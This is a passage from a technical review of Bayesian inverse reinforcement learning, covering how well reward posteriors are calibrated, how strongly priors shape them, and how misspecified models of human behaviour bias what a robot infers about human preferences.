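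Bajgar and colleagues (2026) saw this in a 3×3 gridworld. With $\lambda = 0.2$, AVRIL's standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where the reference samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it was below 0.001 in eight states, and with $\lambda = 0.1$, the distribution was essentially the prior. They point out that Chan and van der Schaar give no advice on choosing $\lambda$.

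Chan and van der Schaar mostly tested how well AVRIL imitates experts, measuring its returns in control tasks and how often it matched doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics. Their evidence on uncertainty is a heat map of one gridworld, where the standard deviation was higher in places the expert had not visited. Uncertainty should be higher there, but the map doesn't show whether the standard deviations are the right size. AVRIL can also be too uncertain. In a 2×2 gridworld, Mandyam and colleagues found that its distribution for one state was almost flat, although the true reward was zero and samples from the original Bayesian IRL algorithm were close to the true rewards.

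### QVIRL: a joint distribution over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues published an alternative, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), in August 2026. Like ValueWalk, it starts from Q-values and works back to rewards, but it fits a distribution instead of sampling:

1. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. The result is a joint normal distribution over Q-values.
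2. QVIRL predicts the expert's actions by averaging the Boltzmann formula over this distribution, using an approximation. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and one action's Q-value is higher by 1 on average. The expert picks that action 88% of the time if the difference is certain, but the prediction drops to 70% if the difference has a standard deviation of 2.
3. The Bellman equation turns the Q-values into rewards. It contains the highest Q-value in the next state, and the highest of several normal variables is not itself normal. QVIRL replaces it with a normal variable of approximately the same mean and variance, adding one action at a time.
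4. Training adjusts the network to predict the demonstrated actions while keeping the resulting reward distribution close to the prior.

The correlations are essential in step 3. When an action leads to one known next state with value $V'$, the variance of the reward is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(Q) - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q,V') + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V')$$

If $Q$ and $V'$ both have a standard deviation of 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward's standard deviation is 6.7 when they are independent but only 0.8 when their correlation is 0.99.

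QVIRL also departs from the standard ELBO by taking the logarithm of each action's average probability instead of averaging the logarithm. This penalises wide distributions less, so it may offset some of the usual shrinkage. But it also means the best solution is not generally the exact posterior, even if the posterior is normal.

### Coverage in 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two methods in 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, using 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference posterior. Each robot saw five five-step demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 2$. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for AVRIL by comparing AVRIL with ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds. A user without a reference sampler could not do this.

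| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of predicted policy from ValueWalk's (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

Correctly centred normal posteriors would have AVRIL's coverage of 52.1% if they were 43% as wide as they should be. But shrinking every posterior by that much would lower the log density by only about 1.4, and AVRIL's was lower by 5.1, so some of its intervals must have been much too narrow or far from the true reward. This is hard to see from the predicted policies, because QVIRL's were only slightly closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's were.

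The conditions favoured good coverage because the true rewards were drawn from the prior, a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and the methods used the expert's actual $\beta$. However, the generator made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, and the prior did not reflect this link between reward and terminal status. That may be why even ValueWalk fell slightly short of 90%.

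QVIRL's 90.1% coverage is also less impressive than it looks, because the prior alone would have passed the same test. The prior's average log density would have been about −2.52, only 0.09 below ValueWalk's. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states and gave little information about most of the rewards. AVRIL did far worse than the prior, and QVIRL had little room to improve on it. Errors could also cancel in the average, since 80% coverage in 25 visited states and 96.5% in the other 39 would still give 90%.

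### Good coverage, weaker tails

Bajgar and colleagues then used each posterior to plan two policies. One maximised the mean return and the other maximised CVaR, here the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last two columns give scores under ValueWalk's posterior instead, and these can exceed 100.

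| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

Planning for bad cases with QVIRL lowered the expected return by 16.8 points and raised the worst-case score by 0.7, well within the margin of error. With ValueWalk, the same change lowered the expected return by only 4.4 points and raised the worst-case score by 2.2. ValueWalk's ordinary policy also did better in the worst 10% of cases than QVIRL's cautious one. So although QVIRL's average coverage was near-perfect, the tail of its posterior, which a cautious planner uses, was less accurate.

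QVIRL's mean policy was already 10.9 points behind ValueWalk's in the worst cases, so most of the 12.4-point gap between the cautious policies existed before either method planned for the tail. ValueWalk also had the advantage of being evaluated under its own posterior. A more independent check would compare the policies' true returns in the worst 10 of the 100 gridworlds, but the paper gives only averages.

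One likely cause is that QVIRL's approximate posterior is normal. In the 3×3 gridworld, many of the reference posteriors for rewards had a long tail on the low side. Suppose a plan's return is 1 minus an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, which gives the return a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A normal approximation with the same mean and standard deviation puts the average of the worst 10% of returns at −1.75, when it is actually −2.30. The approximation's 90% interval still looks fine because it contains the true return 93% of the time, but every return it misses is below the interval. Errors in the correlations between states could have a similar effect, and Bajgar and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

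### Choosing what to ask

QVIRL did better at choosing questions, which only requires ranking them correctly. In the gridworlds, each method began with one demonstration and could ask for up to 30 more. Each time, it used a rule that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2025 to pick the starting state expected to reveal the most about the rewards. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10 questions. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty doesn't change enough as answers arrive, which fits the calculation above, where the variance doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

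### Larger tasks have no reference

QVIRL takes minutes on one processor core for most tasks, and up to about seven hours on a graphics processor for an Atari game. Bajgar and colleagues used it to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), drive on a simulated motorway (Highway) and play Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels. They measured returns and the log probability of held-out expert actions. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701 points against 740 for IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a single Q-function, but had a better log probability (−5.2 against −9.0). In Lunar Lander, it also learned much faster from queries it selected than from random ones.

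None of these experiments measures the coverage of the rewards, and there is no reference posterior to compare with. The gridworld results can't be assumed to carry over, because in continuous environments QVIRL multiplies the KL term by a weight that the user sets. Halving that weight is roughly equivalent to counting every demonstration twice, which would narrow the distribution by about 30% wherever the data dominate. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training also adjusts the width of the prior.

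A user could choose the weight that best predicts held-out expert actions, but those actions come from states that experts visit. A cautious planner most needs accurate uncertainty in the states that experts avoid.

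## How much of the answer comes from the prior over rewards?

In states that experts avoid, even an exact posterior may be little more than the prior. Elsewhere the prior usually matters less as data accumulate, which is easiest to see from the logarithm of Bayes' theorem:

$$\log P(R\mid D) = \log P(R) + \sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log P(a\mid s,R) - \log P(D)$$

The prior contributes one term to the log-odds, while every observed action adds another. In the lawn example, each detour raises the log-odds that the lawn matters by 1, and each crossing lowers them by 1. Starting from a prior of 10% instead of 50% lowers the log-odds by 2.2, which three extra detours more than offset.

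Another candidate is "lawn and roses matter". The roses grow behind the house, where the walker never goes, so this candidate gives every walk from the gate to the door the same probability as "lawn matters" does. The ratio between the two posterior probabilities therefore stays equal to the ratio between the priors, however many walks the robot sees.

In econometrics, an identified set is a set of parameter values that fit unlimited data equally well. The data show which identified set contains the truth, but as *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) puts it, the likelihood is flat within that set, so the data never change the prior's relative probabilities there.

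### Nine choices in ten

Suppose a person picks option A over option B nine times in ten, over thousands of choices. By the Boltzmann formula,

$$\beta\,(r_A - r_B) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

The reward difference is 2.2 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.44 if $\beta$ is 5. An owner who tolerates a loss of up to 1 point would let a robot pick B if $\beta$ is 5 but not if it is 1, and the robot can't learn which value is right from more choices between A and B. Adding options doesn't help, because their choice frequencies determine only the ratios between reward differences. The robot can work out the scale if it knows one difference in advance (say, that a minute's delay lowers the reward by 1 point) and $\beta$ is the same for every choice.

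Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also put a prior on $\beta$ and infer it together with the rewards. They therefore don't have to assume a value for $\beta$, but the priors then determine how the 2.2 divides between $\beta$ and the reward difference. For example, if the prior for $\log\beta$ is flat over a very wide range, we would learn from thousands of choices only that A is better than B, so the posterior for the difference would be just the positive half of its prior. If that prior is normal and centred on zero, the posterior mean is 0.8 when the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 8 when it is 10.

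If nobody offers option C, and its reward is independent of the other options' rewards under the prior, the robot learns nothing about C's reward.

Something similar happens when decisions follow one another in time. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that the reward functions that lead a Boltzmann-rational person to a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

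$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

where $V$ can be any function of the state. Unlimited demonstrations fix the last term if $\beta$ is known, but they leave $V$ to the prior. In a world with 144 states and five actions, that means 144 free numbers behind the 720 rewards. This is the potential shaping described earlier, so it is harmless until the robot moves to an environment with different transitions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resolves the same kind of ambiguity by preferring reward functions that are sparse or have a simple structure, which is also a prior.

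Comparisons can also leave parts of the objective undetermined. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that, under the standard preference model, comparisons of single steps provide no information about the discount factor. A reward of 2 after ten steps is worth less than a reward of 1 now if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but more if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

### What common priors imply

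Brown and Niekum say the prior could be uniform, normal or Beta, but they use a uniform prior throughout. Brown and colleagues also use a uniform prior when choosing questions. The table compares four families of priors, all adjusted to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its figures also apply to the posterior for any option that the data contain no information about.

| Prior | Assumption | Average of worst 10% | Average of worst 1% | Chance of a value below −3 |
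|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½), rescaled | Most rewards are near one of two extremes | −1.39 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Uniform | All values between two limits are equally likely | −1.56 | −1.71 | 0 |
| Normal | Most rewards are near the middle | −1.75 | −2.67 | 0.13% |
| Laplace | Most rewards are very close to the middle, but a few are extreme | −1.85 | −3.47 | 0.72% |

The families differ most in the far tail. A planner that looks at the worst 1% of cases would be more than twice as pessimistic about option C with a Laplace prior as with a Beta prior. With a uniform or Beta prior, no evidence could lead the robot to conclude that C is worth less than −3.

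A prior that is flat for each reward can be far from flat for returns. Suppose each state has an independent reward, uniform between −1 and 1. A route through 100 different states then has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a total below −20, because good and bad rewards mostly cancel. Staying in one unfamiliar state for 100 steps has a 40% chance of such a total. A cautious robot would therefore keep moving, even though nobody intended the prior to favor movement.

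A flat prior over rewards also isn't flat over policies. Lazzati and Metelli consider a person in state 1 who can stay there or move to state 2, where two actions both lead back to state 2. All four rewards have a uniform prior, and the discount factor is close to 1. There are four deterministic policies, but each of the two that stay in state 1 is optimal for only a sixth of the reward functions, not a quarter. Staying is best only if its reward exceeds both rewards in state 2, so the prior gives a two-thirds chance that the person will leave. With nine actions in state 2, the chance would be 90%.

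Lazzati and Metelli propose a prior that makes all deterministic policies equally likely by limiting values and the value lost by choosing a worse action, instead of limiting the rewards themselves. But this prior depends on the environment, and they show that it may again be biased in a different one. They present it as a mathematical tool and don't assume that real reward functions follow it, so it does not guarantee coverage.

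When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the prior over rewards also depends on the features' units. With the same normal prior on the weight, measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the standard deviation of its contribution to the reward by 100.

More elaborate priors correlate the rewards of different options. A Gaussian process assumes that options with similar features have similar rewards, so data about A can reduce the uncertainty about C. The size of the reduction depends on the distance between A and C relative to a length scale. If the robot learns A's reward exactly and C is two units away, the common squared-exponential form reduces C's standard deviation from 1 to 0.99 with a length scale of 1, but to 0.47 with a length scale of 4.

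Hierarchical priors let people or parts of a demonstration share reward functions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a method that groups demonstrations using a "Chinese restaurant process", so the user doesn't have to specify the number of groups. Each new item joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a chosen constant. For 100 items, the expected number of groups is about 5 if the constant is 1 and about 24 if it is 10. If the prior favors too few groups, the model may treat someone with unusual preferences as a typical person making mistakes. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) extends nonparametric methods to larger problems with several experts.

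An IRL method may imply a prior even if it doesn't mention one. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that five earlier IRL algorithms are equivalent to finding the reward function with the highest posterior density under some choice of prior and likelihood. Four correspond to a uniform prior and one, maximum margin planning, to a Gaussian, so most of the differences between them come from the likelihood. None of the five produces a distribution over reward functions, so a safety rule can't use their output to measure uncertainty about the reward.

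### Features left out of the prior

If the reward is $w^\top\phi(x)$ and the weights have posterior covariance $\Sigma$, the variance of a plan's reward is $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$. Suppose the robot's only features are minutes and grass, and a child has left a toy on the path. The toy doesn't change the path's features, so each reward function in the posterior gives the path the same score with or without it. The robot therefore has no uncertainty about crushing the toy, and better sampling or more demonstrations won't add any. In inverse reward design, the robot could be unsure about lava only because its reward functions included a weight for lava.

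Arora and Doshi note that IRL is accurate only if the chosen features cover everything the expert cares about. The designer can add features that never appeared in training, such as raw sensor readings, but this makes the robot cautious about anything new. If a plan involves 100 unfamiliar features of size 1, each with an independent weight of standard deviation 1, its reward has a standard deviation of 10. The demonstrations contain none of these features, so they can't be used to check whether this much uncertainty makes the robot too cautious.

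### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the robot knows how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where the planner $p$ contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. They also assume the robot knows $\pi$ in every state, so no further observation of behaviour can help.

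Without limits on the planner, every reward function fits the policy $\pi$, because a planner could ignore its input and always produce $\pi$. Many problems are similarly unsolvable without assumptions, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A prior based on this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit.

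Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, since applying $p$ to $R$ does exactly that. The simplest pair is therefore about as long as $\pi$ itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly any longer:

| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | The person never makes a mistake |
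| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | The person always does the worst thing |

The remaining premise is that a sensible pair, one that matches human judgements about which actions are mistakes, is much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, but argue that such a pair has to specify the size of every bias, for example that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about rationality also vary between cultures, and even with the order of questions, so a sensible pair contains information that isn't in $\pi$. If it needs 100 extra bits, the prior makes each absurd pair about $10^{30}$ times more probable. If the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, and a preference for simplicity still doesn't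 identify it.

They add that reversing the signs of both planner and reward leaves the policy unchanged and barely changes the pair's complexity. This point is weaker than it may seem, because a difference of only ten bits would make one version about 1,000 times as probable as the other. But which version is favored would depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible pair is short in some languages, but choosing such a language requires already knowing the answer. They argue that counting computation time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't remove it either, because the absurd pairs include ones where the planner or the reward is trivial. Requiring the two to be similarly complex would exclude these three pairs, but one could build other absurd pairs that spread the complexity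 between planner and reward.

A better reply is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's preferences, so they must share some of these assumptions. Bayesian IRL makes one by assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. The argument therefore doesn't show that Bayesian IRL must fail, but the method's confidence that the person prefers A to B, rather than B to A, depends on an assumption that behaviour can't verify.

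Richer data help with some of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices can guarantee that a learned reward transfers, even if they don't fully identify the reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes other work that uses several environments to rule out candidate rewards. But these results narrow down the rewards for a known type of planner and don't identify the planner itself.

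Evidence about how a person thinks could help distinguish between reward functions that fit the same behavior. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and be judging from her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites. Reading the algorithm in her head would show which is correct, if we also knew what its variables meant. A more conventional option is to learn the planner separately, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried this.

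### Experiments that vary the prior

Few experiments change only the prior and measure the effect. Choi and Kim ran the original Bayesian IRL sampler in grid worlds with a uniform prior and with the Gaussian prior that had generated the true weights. The robot had ten demonstrations of 50 steps each.

| Number of weights | Weight error, uniform | Weight error, Gaussian | Policy loss, uniform | Policy loss, Gaussian |
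|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The correct prior reduced the error in the weights by a factor of about four every time, but the policy got worse in the two smaller problems. The results are averages over ten training sets, given without margins of error, so the differences in policy loss may be partly noise. The weight errors are also a poor measure of what the robot learned from the data. In the smallest problem, maximum margin planning had nearly the same weight error as Choi and Kim's method with the Gaussian prior (0.85 and 0.83), but its policy loss was 10.74, compared with 0.16 for their method.

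Choi and Kim also give an example with five states in a row. The true reward is 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, and the robot has to infer the first and last rewards. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean recommends the wrong action in two states. With normal priors centred on the true rewards, it is still wrong in one. This is weaker evidence against the posterior mean than it seems, because the normal priors had a standard deviation of 1 and Choi and Kim restricted all rewards to between 0 and 1. Truncated to that range, the priors are almost flat, with means of about 0.47 and 0.54 instead of 0.1 and 1.

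Neither experiment measured coverage. Bajgar and colleagues measured it, but they drew the true rewards from almost the same prior as the robot's, so the effect of a wrong prior on coverage is largely untested in Bayesian IRL.

### Sensitivity analysis for a safety case

A quick check is to raise the prior or the likelihood to a power near 1 and see how the posterior changes. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) explains that this approximates strengthening or weakening the prior or the data. If a quantity changes with the prior but not with the likelihood, its uncertainty comes from the prior.

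In the earlier examples, the action's value $U$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If this distribution comes entirely from a normal prior, raising the prior to the power 1.25 reduces the standard deviation to 0.89. That is below the certificate's threshold of 0.91, so the certificate changes from "refuse" to "certify". An owner should not rely on a certificate that such a small change in the prior can reverse.

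However, raising a uniform prior to any power leaves it unchanged, so the check would find no sensitivity to the prior in Brown and Niekum's method, even if the bounds depended heavily on it. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* warns that finding no sensitivity to power-scaling doesn't rule out sensitivity to other changes.

Economists have a more thorough method, which Giacomini and Kitagawa published in 2021. The analyst keeps one prior for what the data can identify, tries every possible prior for the rest, and reports the range of results. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that in some economic models, this method has shown that much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the prior. In the paper's own study of the oil market, however, the prior had little influence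 on the estimated effects of a supply shock.

In the choice between A and B, if $\beta$ can be anything from 1 to 5, the reward difference can be anything from 0.44 to 2.2. That range includes the owner's limit of 1 point, so the data don't justify letting the robot pick B. For option C, the range includes every value the designer allows. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where, without limits on the rewards, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, so even this method depends on limits that someone has to choose.

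An ordinary credible interval doesn't show this. Suppose that, among the combinations that fit the data, the prior is uniform over $\beta$ from 1 to 5. The 90% interval for the reward difference then runs from 0.46 to 1.83 and excludes 2.2, which fits the data just as well. If $\beta$ is really 1, the true difference is 2.2, and the interval will miss it no matter how many choices the robot sees. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) therefore recommends reporting the identified set and the prior within it alongside the credible interval.

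A safety case for a robot that relies on its posterior would need to go through roughly these steps:

1. Simulate returns and policies from the prior in the environment where the robot will work, and check that they are plausible.
2. Compare prior and posterior for the quantity the decision uses, to see how much the data narrowed it.
3. Repeat the inference with other prior families, reward scales, values of $\beta$ and sets of features, and report which changes reverse the decision.
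4. Measure coverage with true rewards drawn from priors other than the robot's.

Reweighting the existing samples can reduce the computation needed for the third step, but it can't add reward functions that the original prior excluded. The fourth step would expose errors that tests with matching priors miss. For example, if the standard deviation of people's rewards for option C is twice what the robot's normal prior assumes, its 90% intervals for C will contain the true value only 59% of the time, and observing more choices between A and B won't raise that percentage.

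## What happens to the posterior when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong?

Each new observation can make a wrong model of the demonstrator more harmful, whereas more data usually reduce the harm from a wrong prior, at least for the parts of the reward that behaviour reveals.

Suppose a walker has no preference between crossing a lawn and going around it, but goes around 60% of the time out of habit. A robot assumes the walker is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$ and infers $d$, the reward for going around minus the reward for crossing. The true $d$ is 0, but under the robot's model a 60% detour rate means $d = \ln(0.6/0.4)/2$, or about 0.2. After $n$ walks, the posterior is typically centered about 0.2 too high, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$.

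| Walks | Posterior standard deviation | Typical distance from centre to truth | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 standard deviation | 74% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 standard deviations | 36% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 standard deviations | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 20 standard deviations | 0% |

### Where the posterior settles

This is an instance of a general theorem. If the data come from a distribution $p_0$ that the assumed model $p_\theta$ may be unable to match, the posterior concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from $p_0$:

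$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right]$$

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that for smooth models with a finite number of parameters and a unique $\theta^*$, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whether or not $\theta^*$ is the true value. For the habitual walker, $\theta^*$ is $d = 0.2$. The model reproduces the 60% detour rate exactly at that value, so the divergence is zero and comparing predicted walks with observed ones would not reveal that the model is wrong.

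The problem persists with more flexible models and faster algorithms. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that posteriors over infinitely many parameters can concentrate in the same way. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei) proves that variational approximations centre on the same value.

The posterior can also have the wrong width, even as a statement about $\theta^*$. Suppose the walker picks a path on Monday and repeats it until Friday. The robot treats 100 walks as 100 separate decisions, but the walker has made only 20, so the robot's estimate varies $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times as much as its posterior implies. Its 90% intervals then contain $\theta^*$ only 54% of the time. The posterior can also be too wide. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the model assumes measurement noise with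 variance 1. Coverage falls towards zero if the real noise is much larger, and rises towards 100% if it is much smaller.

### Which errors each model tolerates

A robot may still act well on a biased estimate if the estimate ranks its options correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is guaranteed. They suppose the robot has unlimited data, so it knows the person's policy exactly, and that it learns a reward function that would produce that policy under its assumed model. They ask whether every such reward function agrees with the true one, either about which policies are optimal or about the ranking of all policies.

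The analysis covers three models of the demonstrator. In the first, the demonstrator always acts optimally, and in the second, it is Boltzmann-rational. In the third, maximum causal entropy, it maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the randomness of its actions, so it takes its future randomness into account when it plans.

| Assumed model | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
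|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If nothing but $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If nothing but $\alpha$ is wrong |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust, because the person's error rates can have almost any pattern as long as the best action in each state is also the most common one. But systematic biases can violate even this condition. If the habitual walker slightly preferred crossing the lawn but still went around it 60% of the time, the robot would learn the wrong preference.

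None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.90 and the person's is really 0.91. The robot's data can't distinguish a reward function from the same function with potential shaping at 0.90. At 0.91, that shaping no longer cancels:

$$0.90\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - 0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

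The bracket is harmless, but the last term makes a real change to the reward. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, this term lowers the reward for entering that state by 10 points. An owner who corrected the discount factor in the robot's planner but kept the learned rewards could therefore make the robot's behaviour worse. Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem, as in the earlier example of the door that leads to two rooms.

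These mistakes are easy to make. Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. People may not even have a constant discount factor, since behavioural research suggests they discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

The 2023 results treat two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so they don't show how bad the errors are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and can reach 1 when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At 0.5, the two standardised reward functions are vectors 60 degrees apart.

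They also show that any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward is fragile to small changes in behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks an option 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01 points and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so a bias of half a percentage point can reverse the inferred ranking. The distance does not reflect how small the stakes are, because it standardises every reward function to the same size. An owner who can tolerate a loss of 0.5 points need not worry about one wrong choice of this kind, but a robot that makes it 1,000 times would lose 10 points.

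These worst-case results prove that a bad reward function fits the data, but not that the posterior gives it much probability. A prior could make a potential of 1,000 very improbable when ordinary rewards are around 1. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of the failures, provided the true one remains in the set.

### Tolerance and calibration

Tolerating an error in this sense is weaker than being calibrated. If only $\beta$ is wrong, a Boltzmann-rational model still learns the right ranking. But because $\beta$ trades off against the scale of the rewards, the model's intervals can shrink around reward differences that are several times too large or too small. The robot would then choose the right policy but report a wrong bound on its loss.

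A failure of tolerance also does not prove that a posterior is overconfident. The theorems describe a robot that settles on one reward function, whereas a posterior could spread over all the functions that fit and give the true one a reasonable share of the probability.

They also assume that the robot never sees behaviour that its model rules out. The Boltzmann-rational model easily satisfies this if any reward function is allowed, because every policy that gives each action nonzero probability is exactly Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. A biased person then looks just like an unbiased person with different preferences. Restricting the reward to a function of a few features makes a poor fit easier to notice, but may exclude the true reward.

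### How much small errors matter on average

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, although it also starts with a worst case. For any data set of continuous actions, it constructs a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes but whose true reward parameters are very far from the robot's estimate. The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the recorded actions. This barely affects the demonstrator's overall behaviour, but the robot's likelihood depends only on the probabilities at those actions. Real people are unlikely to have biases of this kind.

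Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least a constant $c$. The robot's estimate $\tilde\theta$ then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{assumed}})\big]$$

where both policies use the true reward, and the average on the right covers the states the person visits. For the habitual walker, the divergence is 0.02 and $c$ is about 1, so the bound allows an error of about 0.2, almost exactly the error the robot makes.

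The bound can be much looser for other biases. Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this bound is about 11, more than 500 times the walker's divergence. The guarantee is then nearly useless, which fits Skalse and Abate's concern about discounting.

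In their experiments, however, small errors in the human model had little effect on the inferred reward. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events or undervalued the future, and found that the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly as the assumed policy diverged from the real one. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, trained a policy to imitate them, and used that policy to stand in for real human behaviour. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the robot's model moved from near-optimal play towards the human policy, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

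In each of these tests the robot had to infer a single number, such as the position of the pad, so potential shaping and other ambiguities could not arise. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption that one reward function fits best, and point out that two reward functions can be numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference that nobody notices.

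They also studied point estimates, and an error that is small for a point estimate can be large for a posterior. An error of 0.2 lowers the log score by about 2 if the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, and by about 200 if it is 0.01.

### When the robot knows the bias, and when it doesn't

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) scored whole posteriors in *Human irrationality*. They built 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. Three unknown rewards could each take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. The problem was small enough to calculate the posterior exactly, so a poor score could not come from a bad sampler. The score was the log loss (minus the log score), so lower is better.

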